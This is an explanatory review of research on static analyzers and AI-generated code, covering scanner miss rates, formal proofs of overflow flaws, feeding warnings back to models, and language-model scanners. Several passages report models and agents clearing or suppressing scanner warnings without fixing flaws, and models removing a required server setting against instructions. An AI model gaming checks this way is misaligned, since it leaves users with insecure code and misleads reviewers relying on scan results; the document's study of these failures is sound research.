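Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared scanners with human judgement on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. Each task was meant to invite one particular weakness, and a reviewer checked every program for it. A second reviewer checked a tenth of them, and the two agreed closely. The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the programs. The scanners' results work out roughly as follows for every 100 programs, 39 of them vulnerable:

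| | Programs flagged | Flagged and vulnerable | Vulnerable but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20 | 13 | 26 |
| Semgrep | 40 | 21 | 18 |
| Flagged by both | 15 | 12 | 27 |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed nearly half. A team that ran both and investigated every warning would still miss about 42%. Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure and the reviewers classified 61% as secure, but these were often not the same programs. A scanner's total can therefore look accurate even when many of its individual results are wrong.

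Miss rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python code from three models, using benchmarks that had their own ways of judging security. On one benchmark, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On another, whose creators had chosen tasks that set off scanners, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. But they also flagged most of the secure programs, and 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure.

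Those last figures rely on a language model's judgement of which programs were secure. When two experts labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33, mostly because one was stricter. Some of the difference between scanner results and people's judgements may therefore come from different standards for what counts as a vulnerability.

### "Broken by Default"

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a much higher miss rate. They had seven models write 3,500 programs from 500 prompts, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Their own scanner, COBALT, first looks for suspicious patterns. Where possible, it then turns the suspicious code into a formula for Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves there are none. This is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof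 to check software.

For example, a C program that stores *n* numbers of four bytes each must reserve 4*n* bytes of memory. If it calculates the size in 32 bits, a result of 2³² or more wraps around to a small number. Z3 can find a value of *n* that causes this, such as 2³⁰ + 1:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

Blain and Noiseux call a finding formally proven when the solver Z3 produces a value that would trigger the flaw. In one example, the value would make the program reserve four bytes for more than a billion numbers, then write over neighbouring memory.

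COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, and the rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Only 1,055 findings had a proof. Even if each was in a different program, they would cover 30% of the programs, so much of the 55.8% comes from pattern matching alone.

The comparison with other scanners used a smaller, earlier set of 250 programs, which had 90 proven flaws. Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL together flagged the code behind two of the 90. In both cases, Semgrep warned about a risky function for joining text, not about the overflow.

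This is good evidence that common scanners don't look for this kind of overflow, but the proofs are weaker than they seem. Z3 could choose any value of *n*, whereas in a real program an earlier check might limit it, or an attacker might have no control over it. COBALT also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but C programs on most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where the example above wouldn't wrap around. Another 22 of the 90 proven flaws were in Python, whose ordinary integers don't overflow, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about them. Blain and Noiseux triggered six of seven selected flaws by running the code, so some of the flaws are real, but seven selected examples aren't enough to estimate how many.

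The prompts were also somewhat artificial. Blain and Noiseux designed every one to produce security-sensitive code, though they describe them as representative of real developers' tasks. The flaw rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, and averaged about 42% across the other three categories. One prompt was for a C function that reads *n* integers and returns them, with no surrounding program that might limit *n*.

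Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, so independent checks are important. Firouzi and Ghafari's study, in which university researchers judged the code by hand, is a partial check. It supports the claim that scanners miss many flaws in AI-written code, but its miss rates of 46% and 66% are well below Blain and Noiseux's 98%. Blain and Noiseux have published their prompts and results, so others can test the claim directly.

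### One rule for many projects

Static analysis is well suited to finding flaws that recur across projects, because one rule can find the same flaw in functions that have no text in common. The researchers who looked for vulnerable file servers on GitHub used it to narrow down the files before trying to run any.

A small set of rules may cover much of what scanners can find in AI-written code. Lunghi and colleagues used 225 Semgrep rules, but only 11 interrupted a model in their main experiment. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this.

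A rule that doesn't suit a project can also produce the same false alarm thousands of times. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about gpac, a multimedia project, mostly because the code didn't check whether certain functions had returned an empty value. Under the project's conventions, those functions never return one, so 4,827 of the warnings were false.

Scanners can't do much about unexplained code. A rule can flag the blocked-accounts fix for catching every kind of error, but it can't show whether an empty list is the right response. A rule can also report a network request with no time limit, but a limit of three seconds would satisfy it whether or not anyone knew why it was three. A project could pass every scan and still be full of code that nobody can explain, and developers who let a model clear the warnings may add more of it.

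### Sending warnings back to the model

A scanner's warning includes a line number and a description of the problem, so it is easy to pass to a model for repair. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built a "just-in-time" pipeline that does this soon after the model writes the code:

1. A Claude model writes a Python program from one of 26 prompts.
2. CodeQL and Bandit scan the program while the same model, in a separate role, reviews it.
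3. The pipeline adds known attack techniques, examples of real vulnerabilities and coding advice to the review.
4. The model rewrites the program.
5. CodeQL and Bandit scan the new version.

Surikov tested four models, with and without the scanners' warnings in the repair request, and ran each combination ten times. The average number of findings per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78, without the warnings and by 57% with them. Between 65% and 75% of the programs then had no findings, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 54% of the first drafts. However, 15% to 22% of the rewrites introduced a new type of finding.

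These results show that models can eliminate scanner warnings, but the code may still be insecure. The same scanners produced the warnings and checked the repairs, so the score left out any flaw they couldn't detect. Surikov didn't test whether the programs still worked, so the share that the repairs broke is unknown.

Lunghi and colleagues tested both. In their main method, Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it gives a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. The researchers then compared each program with one that the same model had written without warnings:

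| Outcome for each warning | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning gone, program works and is now secure | 18.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Warning gone, program works but is insecure | 7.9% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Program no longer works | 9.0% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Warning still there, or original already secure | 62.1% | 63.8% | 56.6% |
| Original didn't work either | 2.8% | 9.4% | 11.3% |

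The models therefore cleared the warning without making the program secure in 6% to 9% of cases. Some of these programs may have had a different flaw from the one flagged, so the models didn't necessarily hide the flagged one. The table may also understate the damage, because the paper's definitions put a program that was already secure in the fourth row even if the model broke it.

Using a scanner did help DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, on the tasks chosen to set off scanners. The share of its programs that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. When it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, the share reached 63.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reviewing the code again. Revising with the scanner took 1.7 times the original amount of generated text, compared with 18.3 times without it.

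Judging repairs by the scanner's own warnings exaggerated the benefit. On the same tasks, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons of code written with and without a scanner's help. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

False alarms can do more harm when a model receives them than when a developer does, because developers often ignore them and models tend to act on them. Some of Lunghi's tasks required a server to accept connections from other computers, and a Semgrep rule warns against that setting. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although they were instructed to prioritize the task over the warning. Other computers could then no longer reach the servers, which also made the servers harder to attack.

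*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that some warnings in real projects disappeared because agents had moved or removed the flagged code or suppressed the warnings, without fixing the underlying problem. Suppression is sometimes correct, such as when a warning is false. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is true, fixes the code or suppresses the warning, then rebuilds the program and reruns the scanner and tests. If the agent wrongly decides that a warning is false, the flaw stays but the next scan doesn't report it.

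Another approach is to change how the model writes code in the first place. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used CodeQL to judge the results but didn't give its warnings to the models. They added up the severity of the weaknesses in each model's code and measured how far each method reduced the total:

| Method | Average reduction, by model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 76% to 83% |
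| Having the model write its own security instructions first | 53% to 69% |
| Giving it a list of security practices | 40% to 50% |
| Showing it insecure code to avoid | 9% to 34% |

Fine-tuning reduced weaknesses by an average of about 80% from the original code, compared with about 60% for the next-best method. The paper's summary wrongly describes fine-tuning as about 80% better than the next-best method. Even the correct comparison gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, because the researchers trained the models on secure solutions to the same ten exercises they used in the test. Showing a model its own insecure code was the least effective method, and in JavaScript it slightly increased the share of programs with a weakness.

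### Scanners built on language models

Language models can also scan code for vulnerabilities. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review programs they had written with proven flaws, the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable. But the test included no safe programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would flag a safe program by mistake.

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, compared 15 scanners on 26 small Python applications that people had made vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. These are six of the results:

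| Scanner | Vulnerabilities found | Correct warnings | Cost per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (rules) | 17.5% | 20.5% | varies |
| SonarQube (rules) | 6.5% | 61.1% | varies |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% | $83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.1% | 77.4% | $136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.0% | 68.3% | $11 |
| Kolega.Dev (specialised) | 80.9% | 38.8% | $25 |

Pellew and Raza's company makes Kolega.Dev. Their preferred score gives finding vulnerabilities nine times the weight of avoiding false alarms, which puts their product first. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads and Kolega.Dev is sixth. The language models' advantage over the rule-based scanners is large either way, but the test probably overstates their performance. The applications have about one vulnerability for every 30 lines, so a warning is much more likely to be right than in ordinary software. The applications are also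 public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Li and colleagues used real software. They tested coding agents and other scanners on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, then ran them on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects. Adding up their results for the two agents and CodeQL gives:

| Scanner | Known vulnerabilities found | False warnings in recent projects |
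|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 (62%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Claude Code | 192 (72%) | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 37 (14%) | 704 of 829 sampled (85%) |

The agents found far more of the known vulnerabilities, though they did worse in large files. Claude Code's false alarm rate was nearly as high as CodeQL's, but it gave so few warnings that a person could check them all. Codex's measured rate was much lower, but Codex also decided which warnings were false. People checked 621 of its decisions and agreed with 94% of them, so the result is probably close to correct. An independent judge would still have been better.

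Scanning code with language models can still be expensive and slow. Li and colleagues also tested five specialised detectors built on language models. The most expensive scan cost $1,247.66 for a single project, and the slowest took more than three days, though both used older models. Neither comparison tested AI-written code, so it is unclear whether language models are as good at finding the flaws that they tend to produce themselves.

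A cheaper option is to run a rule-based scanner and have a model sort its warnings, though this can't catch flaws the scanner misses. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this approach in industry, and the best method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. The most expensive model cost $0.12 per warning, while a person needed 10 to 20 minutes. At those rates, sorting CodeQL's 6,345 warnings about gpac would cost about $760 with the model or take a person more than 1,000 hours.
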